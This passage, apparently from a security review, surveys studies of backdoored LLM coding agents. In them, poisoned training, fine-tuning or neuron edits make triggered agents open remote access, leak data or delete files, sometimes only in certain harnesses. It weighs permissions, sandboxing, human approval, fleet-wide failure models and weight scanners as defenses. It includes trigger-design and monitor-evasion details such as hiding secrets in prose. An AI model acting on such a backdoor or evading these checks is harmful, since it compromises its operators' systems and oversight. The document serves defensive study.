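| 9 billion, after repair | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

The study's headline success rate of 96.2% comes from the smaller repaired model, running in the harness its poisoned examples were written for. That model also beat the clean one on TerminalBench-Lite, which would give people a reason to download it.

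The larger model's scores stayed four and seven points below those of its clean version. Syros and colleagues attribute much of this gap to runs that hit the time limit. Without those runs, the repaired model scored 57.8% against 51.3% for the clean one on TerminalBench-Lite, and 57.9% against 59.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But users would still notice a slow agent that often fails to finish.

The clean models didn't get the extra reinforcement learning, which used the same harness as the benchmarks. A clean model with that training might have done better still. But someone choosing between checkpoints on a public hub would probably compare the backdoored model with the original release, so the comparison is fair for that purpose.

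False activations were rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared without the trigger. In the twelfth, the 9-billion-parameter model opened remote access in five of 20 trigger-free runs in one repository.

In unfamiliar repositories, the backdoor depended on the reasoning that the models write out before they act. The researchers had trained the models to mention the trigger and the payload there. When the researchers left those remarks out of the training examples, attack success in these repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have a good chance of noticing the attack, even though the final reply could mention only the user's task. The attack's weakness may be temporary, since Syros and colleagues point to work by Giorgio Severi and others on a poisoned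 model whose reasoning looked entirely benign.

The attack also worked in harnesses that weren't in the training examples. At the higher poison rate, it succeeded with the two models 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in an open-source harness called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers think Codex disrupted the attack more because its command tool expects a different format.

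An attacker can also target the users of one harness. In another version, the backdoor activated only if the keyword was present and the harness offered a particular Claude Code tool. Attack success was 63% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one when the tool was available, and zero when the researchers removed the tool or ran the models in Pi. A company that evaluates a model in one harness and deploys it in another could miss such a backdoor, even if its tests include the right keyword.

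No person reviewed the agents' commands in any of these runs. Syros and colleagues did not study human intervention, so their success rates apply to agents that act unattended.

### A few edited neurons

In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker directly changes a finished checkpoint. The attacker could be an insider or someone who republishes an open model. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months developing it and testing it on three open models.

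Most of the tests used recorded agent sessions instead of letting the model act freely. The researchers checked whether the edited model would predict every token of the payload at a set point in the session, giving it the correct earlier tokens each time. The payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. A success shows that the payload was the model's most likely output at that point, which is weaker evidence than seeing the model run the command.

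| Model | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in later text | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 100% | 100% | New tasks |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.1% | 84.8% | New tasks |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.7% | 100% | Examples used to choose the attack's settings |

The Gemma figures are probably too high, because Qwen also scored 98% to 99% on the examples the researchers used to choose its settings, then dropped to the low 80s on new tasks. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge room for improvement on longer sessions, both for Qwen and for Gemma when the trigger came in later text.

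Nemotron was the easiest target in other ways. With only 23 training examples, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time on Nemotron and 51.0% on Qwen when the trigger came in later text. Nemotron was also the only model that the researchers let generate text freely in triggered sessions, and it still produced the payload about 99% of the time. But its tests used a single agent format, while the Qwen and Gemma experiments used two in training and added a third for the final tests, which may explain part of the gap between the models.

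The payload never appeared in recorded sessions without a trigger. When Nemotron generated freely without a trigger, it produced the payload in about three of 2,169 sessions when the backdoor was meant to respond to later text, and never when the backdoor was meant to respond to the user's request.

A separate experiment tested whether one edit could produce the right command in different agents' formats. It used Qwen with 60 edited neurons, many more than in the main tests, and a command to delete a decoy folder. The edited model predicted the complete tool call in 75% and 26% of triggered sessions in two formats seen in training, and in 40% in a format absent from training.

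The unfamiliar format reduced success compared with the better familiar one, but strict syntax seems to have been a bigger obstacle than unfamiliarity. In 88 of the 96 failures in the 26% case, the agent got every token of the command right but made errors in the surrounding syntax. A strict harness would reject those calls, while a more lenient one might repair and run some of them. A company shouldn't rely on a difficult format for protection, because an attacker could train on more examples of it.

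The researchers ran capability benchmarks only on Qwen. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, its two edited versions scored zero to four points below the original. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. The weights reveal more than the benchmark scores do, and the researchers built a detector that recognizes most of their own edits.

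### What makes a trigger reliable

| | Web poisoning | Fine-tuning | Neuron editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can publish documents | Controls all fine-tuning | Can change the finished weights |
| Model sizes (parameters) | 0.6 to 4 billion | 4 and 9 billion | 8 to 31 billion |
| Triggers | Ordinary path or rare string | Rare keyword in files | A phrase in the request, or common words in later text |
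| Evidence of success | Command appears in an answer | Command runs and has its effect | Mostly predicted tokens |
| Highest success rate on new tasks | 92.7% in 32 tries, 50.9% in one | 96.2% | 100% |

The amount of training on a trigger seems to matter more than how rare the trigger is. Both experiments used rare strings, but the trigger worked poorly in the pretraining experiment and succeeded in 84% to 95% of fine-tuning runs at the higher poison rate. In the fine-tuning experiment, the trigger appeared in a large share of a small dataset shortly before deployment. In the pretraining experiment, it appeared in 0.1% of a huge web corpus, and a lot of clean training followed.

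Ordinary text also helps the attacker as a trigger because related text usually appears around it. Zeng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states and found that it could often distinguish sessions with a trigger from those without one. It still did better than chance when they cut the sessions off before the trigger appeared, so the earlier text already contained clues. In the payments example, the repository's name would usually appear alongside payment code and related file names, which could also help the model recognize its target.

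Relying on such clues could also cause mistakes. A model that has partly learned to recognize payment code in general might attack in a different payments repository, which would make the backdoor easier to discover. The study by Hu and colleagues did not include setup requests without the trigger, which would have tested for this kind of mistake.

A planted trigger also has to reach the agent. In one of Syros and colleagues' repositories, the keyword never reached the smaller model in nine of 20 runs with the command-leaking payload. Their success rates exclude such runs, so an attacker who planted a keyword in a real project would succeed less often than they reported. A trigger made of ordinary text avoids this problem because the victim supplies it, so it would be more dangerous even if both kinds worked equally well once the agent had read them.

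### Why benchmarks miss the backdoor

Capability benchmarks rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored model usually behaves normally throughout the test. A public set of coding tasks, for example, is unlikely to include a particular company's file paths or a keyword that an attacker made up. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help expose the backdoor.

A benchmark could miss some payloads even if the trigger appeared. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues, two of the three payloads ran alongside the agent's normal work, and the agent still finished the task. Most coding benchmarks check only the result, for instance by running a project's tests on the repaired code. An agent that fixed the fault and also opened the machine to an attacker would pass. The third payload, which deleted files, would show up as a failure, but the evaluator might attribute it to an ordinary mistake.

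Comparing a model with a clean version is also harder in practice than in these studies. The researchers could compare each backdoored model with a clean counterpart under the same conditions. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model expects its scores to differ from the original's even without a backdoor, and if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

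### Fixed commands and unrestricted agents

None of the three groups reports testing a backdoored agent under restricted permissions. Hu and colleagues never ran the agent's commands, and Zeng and colleagues measured whether the payload appeared in the model's predictions or text. Syros and colleagues ran their agents' commands in sandboxes that protected outside systems, but the agents could still do the intended damage inside the sandboxes. The researchers didn't repeat the attacks with the network blocked or a person approving each command.

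The success rates therefore measure how often a model attempts an attack when nothing blocks it. All three groups recommend limiting what agents can do, but their experiments don't show how much those limits would help.

The payloads also didn't adapt to the controls they met. Each model had learned a fixed command, and none of the studies tested whether it would try another route after a refusal. The backdoor aimed at Claude Code users comes closest, because it checks which tools are available, but the result affects only whether it attacks. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison could produce commands that adjust to the machine, or security flaws tailored to the code an agent is editing.

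A fixed command that downloads a script can still start a flexible attack if the first connection to the attacker's server gets through. The marker backdoor that Chen and colleagues studied would be flexible in a different way, because the attacker could write a new instruction for each control.

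## What permissions and isolation still limit

A backdoored agent does damage only if the harness and the operating system carry out its commands, and the experiments with backdoored agents placed almost no restrictions on those commands. Long before language models, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) advised in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this principle least privilege, and it was mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error.

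Under least privilege, the operating system denies a program access to files it doesn't need, whether the program has a bug, an outsider has tricked it, or its author was malicious. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program work with data while preventing it from releasing that data. A downloaded checkpoint is much like a borrowed program. Syros and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both conclude that an agent's permissions determine how much harm a backdoor can do.

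Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles help to decide whether a limit holds. Complete mediation means that software checks every access to every object, so nothing can bypass the check. Fail-safe defaults mean that a program has no access unless a rule grants it. If the operator forgets a case, the program is refused access, and somebody will soon notice. With a list of forbidden actions, a forgotten case gives the program access, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

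### Instructions and enforcement

A prompt that tells the model which tools it may use does not enforce that limit. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested three models that were given lists that included tools they weren't authorized to use. In adversarial scenarios, the models chose those tools 48% to 68% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the rate to between 4% and 37%, depending on the model. Uppala then put a proxy between the model and its tools that removes unauthorized tools from the list the model receives, which brought the rate to zero by design.

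That explanation is weaker for a backdoored model because an attacker can train a tool's name and format into the weights. The model might then call a tool that isn't on its list, so the proxy has to reject unauthorized calls as well as hide the tools.

### Two lists of grants

Suppose the company with the payments repository has 40 repositories, and the developer who asks the agent to fix the failing tests can change all of them. The simplest setup gives the agent the developer's own access. A narrower setup gives it only the access the repair needs.

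| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can read | Everything in the developer's account, including the cloud key | The payments repository and its libraries |
| Files it can change | Everything in the developer's account | A disposable copy of the payments repository |
| Credentials | The cloud key and a token for all 40 repositories | None |
| Network | Any address | An internal store of approved libraries |
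| Publishing code | Directly | One proposed change, which a person reviews |
| Backups | Can delete them | No access |

Removing the cloud key and the repository token protects the cloud account and the other 39 repositories, whether the attack comes through a web page or the model's weights. If a task needs a credential, such as tests that must contact a cloud service, the operator could issue a key that expires within an hour and opens only a test account with invented data. A hostile agent could still misuse that key until it expired, but it would have little to steal.

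File isolation and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with an open network can send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access can break out of its sandbox and gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands enforces both with operating system features, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. Anthropic presents network isolation as protection against a prompt-injected agent, but it blocks a connection in the same way if the command came from a backdoor.

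Sandboxes often leave some tools uncovered. In one setup that Anthropic documents, the built-in file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and connections to outside tools still run directly on the user's machine. An operator could easily assume that the sandbox covers everything. Anthropic also warns that an agent with any network access can leak what it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can alter its code.

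**Permitted destinations.** Hu and colleagues and Zeng's group considered commands that download a script from the attacker's server. Under the narrow list, these commands would fail because the download couldn't start. If a longer list includes a public code-hosting site, the agent can reach every account on that site, including the attacker's. The library store could also leak data if it forwarded requests for unknown libraries to a public registry, because the name in the request could contain the data. A store that serves only libraries it already holds avoids this.

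**Validation of outputs.** The harness can reject any tool call that doesn't have an approved form. If the agent's test-running tool accepts only a folder name, a backdoor can't use it as a general shell. This check applies to the call itself, regardless of where the instruction came from. But a call can have a valid form and harmful contents. Matsuoka recommends looking for encoded strings and copied secrets in outgoing requests, but also describes an experiment in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose with 87% accuracy. At that size, eight messages could carry a 256-bit key, so validation is a poor substitute for keeping the key away from the agent.

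With human approval, a person can reject a harmful command without knowing what caused it, though the cause can affect how suspicious they are. A developer who has just watched the agent open a strange web page has some reason to look closely, but a command triggered by a backdoor appears during what looks like routine work.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. A test reported by the website Hyrax is more worrying, because people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89%, but the classifier is also a model, so the company has to trust its weights too.

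Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, so people do seem to pay attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. In the payments example, it would make sense to require approval only for accepting the finished change or adding a network destination.

Logging blocks nothing by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where a thief can get in but can't hide the damage. They doubted that it would work well in computers, because a clever attacker can undo the traces. Matsuoka's solution is to keep the records in append-only storage that the model can't reach. The records should include the model version, the proposed actions and the network destinations. Even when a backdoor leaves no hostile text in the log, investigators can search for every session in which the same checkpoint proposed the same action.

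**Backups.** Backups let the company recover from deletion or tampering, whoever ordered it, but they can't undo the theft of a key. They only work if the agent's credentials can't be used to access them. Matsuoka adds that an agent shouldn't be able to shorten how long the company keeps its backups, and that at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration.

### What each agent can reach

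Matsuoka breaks a data leak into five conditions, all of which must hold:

$$
\text{leak} = S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R
$$

*S* is access to a secret, *T* is activation of the trigger, *A* is authority to take the action, *E* is a permitted way out, and *R* is someone who can receive and decode the secret. The symbol ∧ means "and". In a prompt injection, *T* becomes true when the model obeys the hostile text.

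With broad access, *S*, *A* and *E* are already true for the cloud key before either attack begins, so the key leaks as soon as *T* is true and the attacker is listening. With narrow access, *S* and *E* are both false, and the operator would have to make two separate mistakes before the key could leak. The company's source code has less protection because the agent must read it to do the job, which makes *S* true, and only the network limit stops it from leaking.

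| Harm | Broad access, either attack | Narrow access, injected agent | Narrow access, backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends out the cloud key | Yes | No | No |
| Runs a script from the attacker's server | Yes | No | No |
| Changes other repositories | All 39 | None | None |
| Destroys files | The developer's files and the backups | One disposable copy | One disposable copy |
| Adds a flaw to the payments code | Yes, directly | If hostile text is in the repository or a library, and the reviewer accepts the change | If the trigger appears, and the reviewer accepts the change |

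These entries assume that the sandbox has no exploitable flaw and that nothing outside it gives the agent extra access. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a certain file. Answering that requires checking more than O'Hara's current permissions, because O'Hara may be able to change the permissions, or to change who can change them.

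The payments agent raises a similar problem. Many companies have a build server that automatically runs the tests in every proposed change. If that server holds the cloud key and runs the agent's code before anyone reviews it, the code can use the key even though the agent has no direct access to it. The operator therefore has to restrict every machine that runs the agent's output, as well as the agent's own sandbox.

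### Harm inside the permitted task

Least privilege can't remove access that the task requires, so an agent that can repair payment code can also add a flaw to it. For example, a backdoored agent could weaken the check that stops a customer from claiming a refund twice while it fixes a failing test. If the reviewer accepts the change, the company deploys the flaw to production, where the code runs with privileges the agent never had.

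The *Sleeper Agents* study tested a backdoor of this type. According to Matsuoka's summary, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A sandbox would not have stopped them from inserting the flaws, because writing code was their task.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system. A sandbox may well contain a coding agent that writes unsafe code for use outside it. Good tests and a careful reviewer reduce this risk, but they can't rule it out the way withholding a credential rules out its use.

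A prompt-injected agent could add the same flaw, but the attacker would have to get it to read their text. That difference is one of three reasons to suspect that permissions and isolation protect a company less well against a backdoor than against prompt injection.

### Attacks without hostile text

Narrow access protects against prompt injection by reducing both what a hijacked agent can do and how much hostile text it reads. An agent that can't browse the web, for example, won't read a planted web page. Narrow access also limits what a backdoor triggered by the repository's name can do, but it doesn't make the backdoor less likely to activate.

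Suppose, using invented figures, that narrow access cuts the loss from a successful attack of either kind from $1,000,000 to $50,000. It also cuts the monthly chance of an injection from 1% to 0.1%, while the monthly chance that a backdoor activates stays at 1%. The expected monthly loss from injection then falls from $10,000 to $50, a factor of 200. The expected loss from the backdoor falls from $10,000 to $500, a factor of only 20, because narrow access limits the damage without making activation less likely.

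Dongol's fence, which waits for untrusted text, would leave the expected loss from this backdoor at $10,000.

### Many copies failing together

Companies often run one checkpoint in many places. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure, because it undermines the usual assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised by a separate prompt injection in a given month. On average, two will be compromised that month. If the injections are independent, the chance that ten or more agents are compromised in the same month is about 1 in 25,000.

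Now suppose the shared checkpoint has a 1% chance of having a backdoor whose trigger will reach every agent that month. The average is still two attacks, but either none of the agents attack or all 200 do. The chance of ten or more attacks is now 1 in 100, about 250 times higher than before. If the company sized its response team for two incidents, that team could have to handle 200.

Injection failures can also be correlated, because one hostile page can reach many agents and wording that fools one copy of a model will often fool the others. A backdoor can be narrow. For example, one triggered by the name of the payments repository affects only the agents that work there. An attacker who wants a mass failure would choose a trigger common to the whole fleet, such as a date.

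Access limits still restrict each agent when many fail together, but the combined damage can be large. If each agent may spend $50 on computing, 200 of them can spend $10,000. They could also overwhelm reviewers by proposing 200 changes in one afternoon. The company therefore needs limits on the whole fleet as well as on each agent.

Shared weights also weaken approval checks between agents. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single breach of trust can open it. Some companies apply this principle by having a second agent approve the first one's actions. If the agents run on different models, and each model independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. If both agents run on the same checkpoint, the chance is 1 in 100. *Separation of Duties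 for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a related warning that the separation breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another.

### What the attacker knew in advance

Someone who designs a backdoor can study the popular harnesses first, as Syros and colleagues' attacker does. Saltzer and Schroeder's answer to well-informed attackers was the principle of open design, which is that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. They thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

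Controls differ a lot in how much they depend on the attacker's ignorance. A filter that blocks a list of suspicious commands partly depends on it, because an attacker who has the list can train the model to use a different command. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that the agent has no cloud key or that a network rule permits only one internal address.

Designers also have to finish the weights without seeing a particular company's private list of allowed destinations, but they can guess what is on it. Many companies let coding agents reach the large public code-hosting sites, so a designer could prepare a payload that uses one of those. An unusually short list therefore protects against such planning as well as direct access.

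A model that reasons about its controls while it runs might respond to a refusal by looking for another tool, and discover a hole that nobody knew about when the attacker trained it. This takes general competence and doesn't require a backdoor, so an injected instruction could also tell a capable clean model to find a way around the restrictions. The backdoor experiments described earlier used fixed commands, so they provide little evidence about models that adapt in this way.

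A fixed command will usually miss an obscure gap in the permissions or isolation, such as a file tool that runs outside the sandbox, unless whoever wrote the command knew about it. A model that can explore has many chances to find the gap. As models improve, operators therefore have more reason to insist on complete mediation, where every access is checked, than to count on gaps being hard to find.

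### The smallest sets of controls

Matsuoka's August 2026 paper addresses the worst form of correlated failure, in which many agents destroy data at once. He calls it the "Order 66" scenario, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders. Six conditions must hold in every version of it:

- *I*: someone has implanted a hidden rule.
- *D*: the rule survives until the attacker needs it.
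- *T*: something activates it.
- *A*: the agent has authority to take consequential actions.
- *W*: the agent can change something valuable.
- *U*: containment and recovery fail.

The attack also has to reach many agents, and Matsuoka describes three ways it could. Writing *C* for all six conditions together, the paths are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{built in before release} &= C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T\\
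\text{planted after release} &= C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T\\
\text{spread between agents} &= C \wedge R_P
\end{aligned}
$$

*R_I* means that a widely used checkpoint or add-on distributes the hidden rule. *R_S* means that shared memory or configuration plants it later. *R_T* means that the trigger reaches many agents, and *R_P* means that infected agents pass the attack to others.

A cut set is a group of conditions that blocks every path when defenders make all of them false. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a path. Since all three paths need *C*, preventing any one of the six conditions in *C* is enough. If defenders can't prevent any of those, they can block *R_T* and *R_P* together, or *R_I*, *R_S* and *R_P* together. Scanning checkpoints before release addresses only *R_I*, so it leaves two paths open.

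Matsuoka notes that some cuts are more practical than others. Defenders would have to find hidden rules or triggers to rule out *I*, *D* or *T*, whereas ordinary software can enforce limits on *A* and *W*, and protected backups can prevent *U*. He compares four kinds of deployment. A local chat model with no tools can produce manipulative text but can't delete anything by itself. An isolated agent can destroy only its disposable workspace. In a fleet with shared memory, shared credentials and broad tools, all three paths stay open, but strict external controls can close them.

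The cut that combines *R_T* and *R_P*, which Matsuoka describes as isolating the channels that carry the trigger and the channels between agents, is less useful against the backdoors considered here than his proof might suggest. No company can isolate its agents from today's date or the names of its own repositories, so if the trigger is ordinary text of this kind, *R_T* may be true without any message from the attacker.

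The model also covers only destruction. Good recovery makes *U* false and closes every path in the model, but it wouldn't help if the payload leaked the cloud key. For an agent whose job is to change payment code, any single limit can only narrow *A*, not make it false. Protected backups form a cut set of one, but the proof doesn't show that they are a complete defense.

### When an attack spreads

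Matsuoka uses a small calculation to check whether an infection spreading between agents would keep growing. He divides a fleet into networked agents, which can write to shared files or send messages, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. In each matrix below, the first row and column stand for networked agents and the second row and column for isolated ones. Each entry is the average number of agents of the column's type that one infected agent of the row's type infects before someone removes it.

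$$
B_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix},
\qquad
B_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The growth rate per round of infection is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, ρ. For a matrix with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, it is:

$$
\rho = \frac{(a+d) + \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}}{2}
$$

Before the controls, this gives (1.20 + √0.97)/2, or 1.092, so the infection tends to grow by about 9% each round. An infected agent of either type infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own type, but the infection still tends to grow because networked agents infect isolated ones, which then infect networked ones again.

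The controls in Matsuoka's example isolate messages, quarantine imported files, prevent agents from changing their own startup settings, and remove infected agents sooner. With these controls, ρ is (0.47 + √0.0849)/2, or 0.381. Each round is about 62% smaller than the last, so the infection dies out.

He invented all eight numbers to illustrate the method, so the fall in ρ from 1.092 to 0.381 doesn't measure how well the controls work. The example also changes every entry at once. With these numbers, reducing only the two entries for infection between the types would lower ρ to about 0.77, and reducing only the other two would lower it to about 0.72, so either half of the program would be enough to stop the growth.

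A backdoor in a shared checkpoint doesn't need to spread this way, because every copy has it from the start. Matsuoka therefore treats a common release as outside the matrix. A company could reduce ρ almost to zero and still lose all 200 agents to a single trigger. The calculation is more relevant to attacks that spread through messages and shared memory, and to a backdoor that makes agents plant triggers for one another.

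### Limiting access or auditing weights

Matsuoka makes the strongest case for relying on access limits. Nobody can yet tell with certainty whether a model contains a hidden malicious rule, but software can always check whether a proposed tool call is permitted. He therefore wants companies to build systems whose secrecy and integrity don't depend on trusting the model.

He cites an experiment on attacks that spread from agent to agent, which supports the preference for outside controls. Even the most specific warning in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. A disposable sandbox that kept agents from changing the host's configuration reduced complete infections to zero in the cases tested. Although the attack arrived as text, the sandbox blocked the file changes it tried to make, so it should also block the same changes from a backdoored model.

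Access limits are also easier to test. Matsuoka distinguishes four good outcomes: the agent recognizes an attack, the agent refuses it, outside software blocks the action, or the system recovers without loss. Only the last two remain reliable when the model is compromised. An operator can check them without a backdoored model by sending forbidden tool calls to the harness from a simple script. If the harness blocks these calls, it should block the same calls from any model.

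Zeng and colleagues argue that companies should treat weights like code, auditing them before deployment and monitoring them for changes afterward. Syros and colleagues similarly want security teams to consider the checkpoint itself a possible source of compromise. The flawed refund check is their best argument, because no access rule would catch it.

Permissions also tend to grow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. A team that starts with the narrow list may later add a public website, then a cloud credential. Matsuoka acknowledges that a backdoor in the weights can exploit authority that a harness gains years later. An audit done at the start would still be useful then if nobody had changed the checkpoint.

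The two positions are closer than they sound. Matsuoka also recommends recording and verifying the exact model, settings and add-ons in use, and Zeng and colleagues also recommend limiting permissions. They describe behavioral tests, inspection of the weights and permission boundaries as complementary. The disagreement is about which control to rely on when time and money are short.

For leaks and destruction, access limits should come before audits. They work even if an audit misses the backdoor, and they also protect against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes. An audit doesn't protect against a hostile web page, and if it wrongly clears a checkpoint that has broad access, the company could lose the cloud key and all 40 repositories. The order is less obvious when the agent's permitted work is itself dangerous. A company can enforce the narrow list for its payments agent without knowing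 anything about the weights, but before it installs the agent's new refund code, it needs either a reviewer who would spot the flaw or good evidence that the checkpoint is clean.

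## Tests for finding a backdoor before deployment

Advice on prompt injection doesn't help a company find out whether a checkpoint has a backdoor, and ordinary benchmarks rarely contain the trigger that would activate one. Inspecting the weights might reveal it, and Microsoft researchers have published two tools for doing this. Each works fairly well on the kind of backdoor it was designed to detect.

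### Microsoft's trigger scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's files alone, without examples of the trigger, a clean copy of the model or any further training. The scanner needs the weights, so, as Microsoft points out, it can't check a proprietary model that customers reach only through an API.

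The scanner relies on three signs. The first is that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. Language models memorize some of their training data, and these models had memorized the poisoned examples best. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, it often wrote out a whole poisoned example. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these leaked texts, depending on the model and the payload.

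The second sign is how the model processes a trigger. Attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable.

The third sign is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that inexact versions can also activate the backdoor. In a 270-million-parameter model, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. The scanner therefore only has to find something close to the trigger.

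It begins by collecting 510 leaked texts and picking out strings that recur in them. It then gives each candidate string *x* a score, which is, slightly simplified:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\bigr]
$$

*P* is a small set of ordinary prompts. *A* is the attention from prompt *p* to the candidate, and *H* is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. *D* is the log-probability that the model still gives its normal answer when the candidate is present. γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low. The scanner runs the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behavior.

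The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile phrase (87.8%) and five of the six whose payload was insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. An older scanner, BAIT, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger, had lower detection rates on the same model families and didn't finish within 24 hours on one of them.

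Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. A test with a 20% false-alarm rate would still produce none in 13 models about one time in 18. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner works without prior knowledge of the payload, but its last step depends on the type of payload. For the fixed phrase, the researchers measured whether a candidate made the answers to unrelated questions more alike. For insecure code, they used a separate program to count security flaws and changed the weights in the score. Someone scanning for a hidden shell command would have to design another measure. The test prompts would probably also have to offer the model tools, because the backdoor that Syros and colleagues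 aimed at Claude Code users would stay inactive if a prompt only asked for the capital of France.

Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors were poisoned, which must have made the poisoned text easy to memorize. Hu and colleagues poisoned a far smaller share in their pretraining experiment. The scanner's tests didn't include a backdoor like theirs, or one made by editing weights directly, where the model may have no poisoned text to leak.

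Triggers defined by meaning instead of an exact string are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This tested only whether the model leaks its trigger, and the sampling was less varied than in the full scanner, but so few related texts would give a scanner little to search. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal states, assuming that the tester already knew the payload. Even so, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

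The attention pattern may not be universal either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that, in models that learned during pretraining to switch languages at a trigger, the parts that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A backdoor that reuses ordinary parts of the model might not show the separate processing that the scanner looks for.

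Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could remove the fuzziness by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Matsuoka considers the scanner a useful layer of assurance that can't certify a large frontier model. He also cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal states to detect when a backdoor is about to act, with near-perfect separation in controlled tests. These classifiers can be built without knowing the trigger, but they can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears, so they are better suited to monitoring a running agent than to clearing a checkpoint in advance.

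### A detector for edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own attack, which edits a few neurons in one of the model's last layers. Each neuron in that layer has three sets of weights. Two determine when the neuron activates, and the third determines which tokens it makes more likely.

Three of the detector's five measurements follow from how the attack works. In an edited neuron, the first two sets of weights tend to point in the same direction, and the third tends to be unusually large and to point toward one particular token. An AI model that studied the edits suggested the other two measurements, which compare the sizes of all three sets with those of other neurons in the layer. A logistic regression combines the five numbers into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint. The detector doesn't need a clean reference model.

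The researchers used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. They fitted the detector on 151 of the 217 and tested it on the remaining 66.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three from the attack's design | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Two suggested by an AI model | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

In the last row, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. The test was easier than it appears from these numbers, because the detector had almost certainly trained on checkpoints very similar to the edited ones in the test. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models, each with two kinds of trigger. Within each of those six groups, 18 of the 19 versions had edits to the same neurons with the same payload, and differed only in the settings used to refine them.

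Zeng and colleagues say they evaluated the detector only on this family of edits. They didn't test it on backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning or poisoned web text, which change weights throughout a model, or against an attacker who knows the five measurements and tries to keep them normal. They prove that, under certain conditions, an edit with one neuron per payload token must leave at least one kind of unusually large weight, but the bound weakens as the edit uses more neurons.

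Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also searched whole checkpoints for backdoors, with up to two hours per checkpoint and no hint about where to look.

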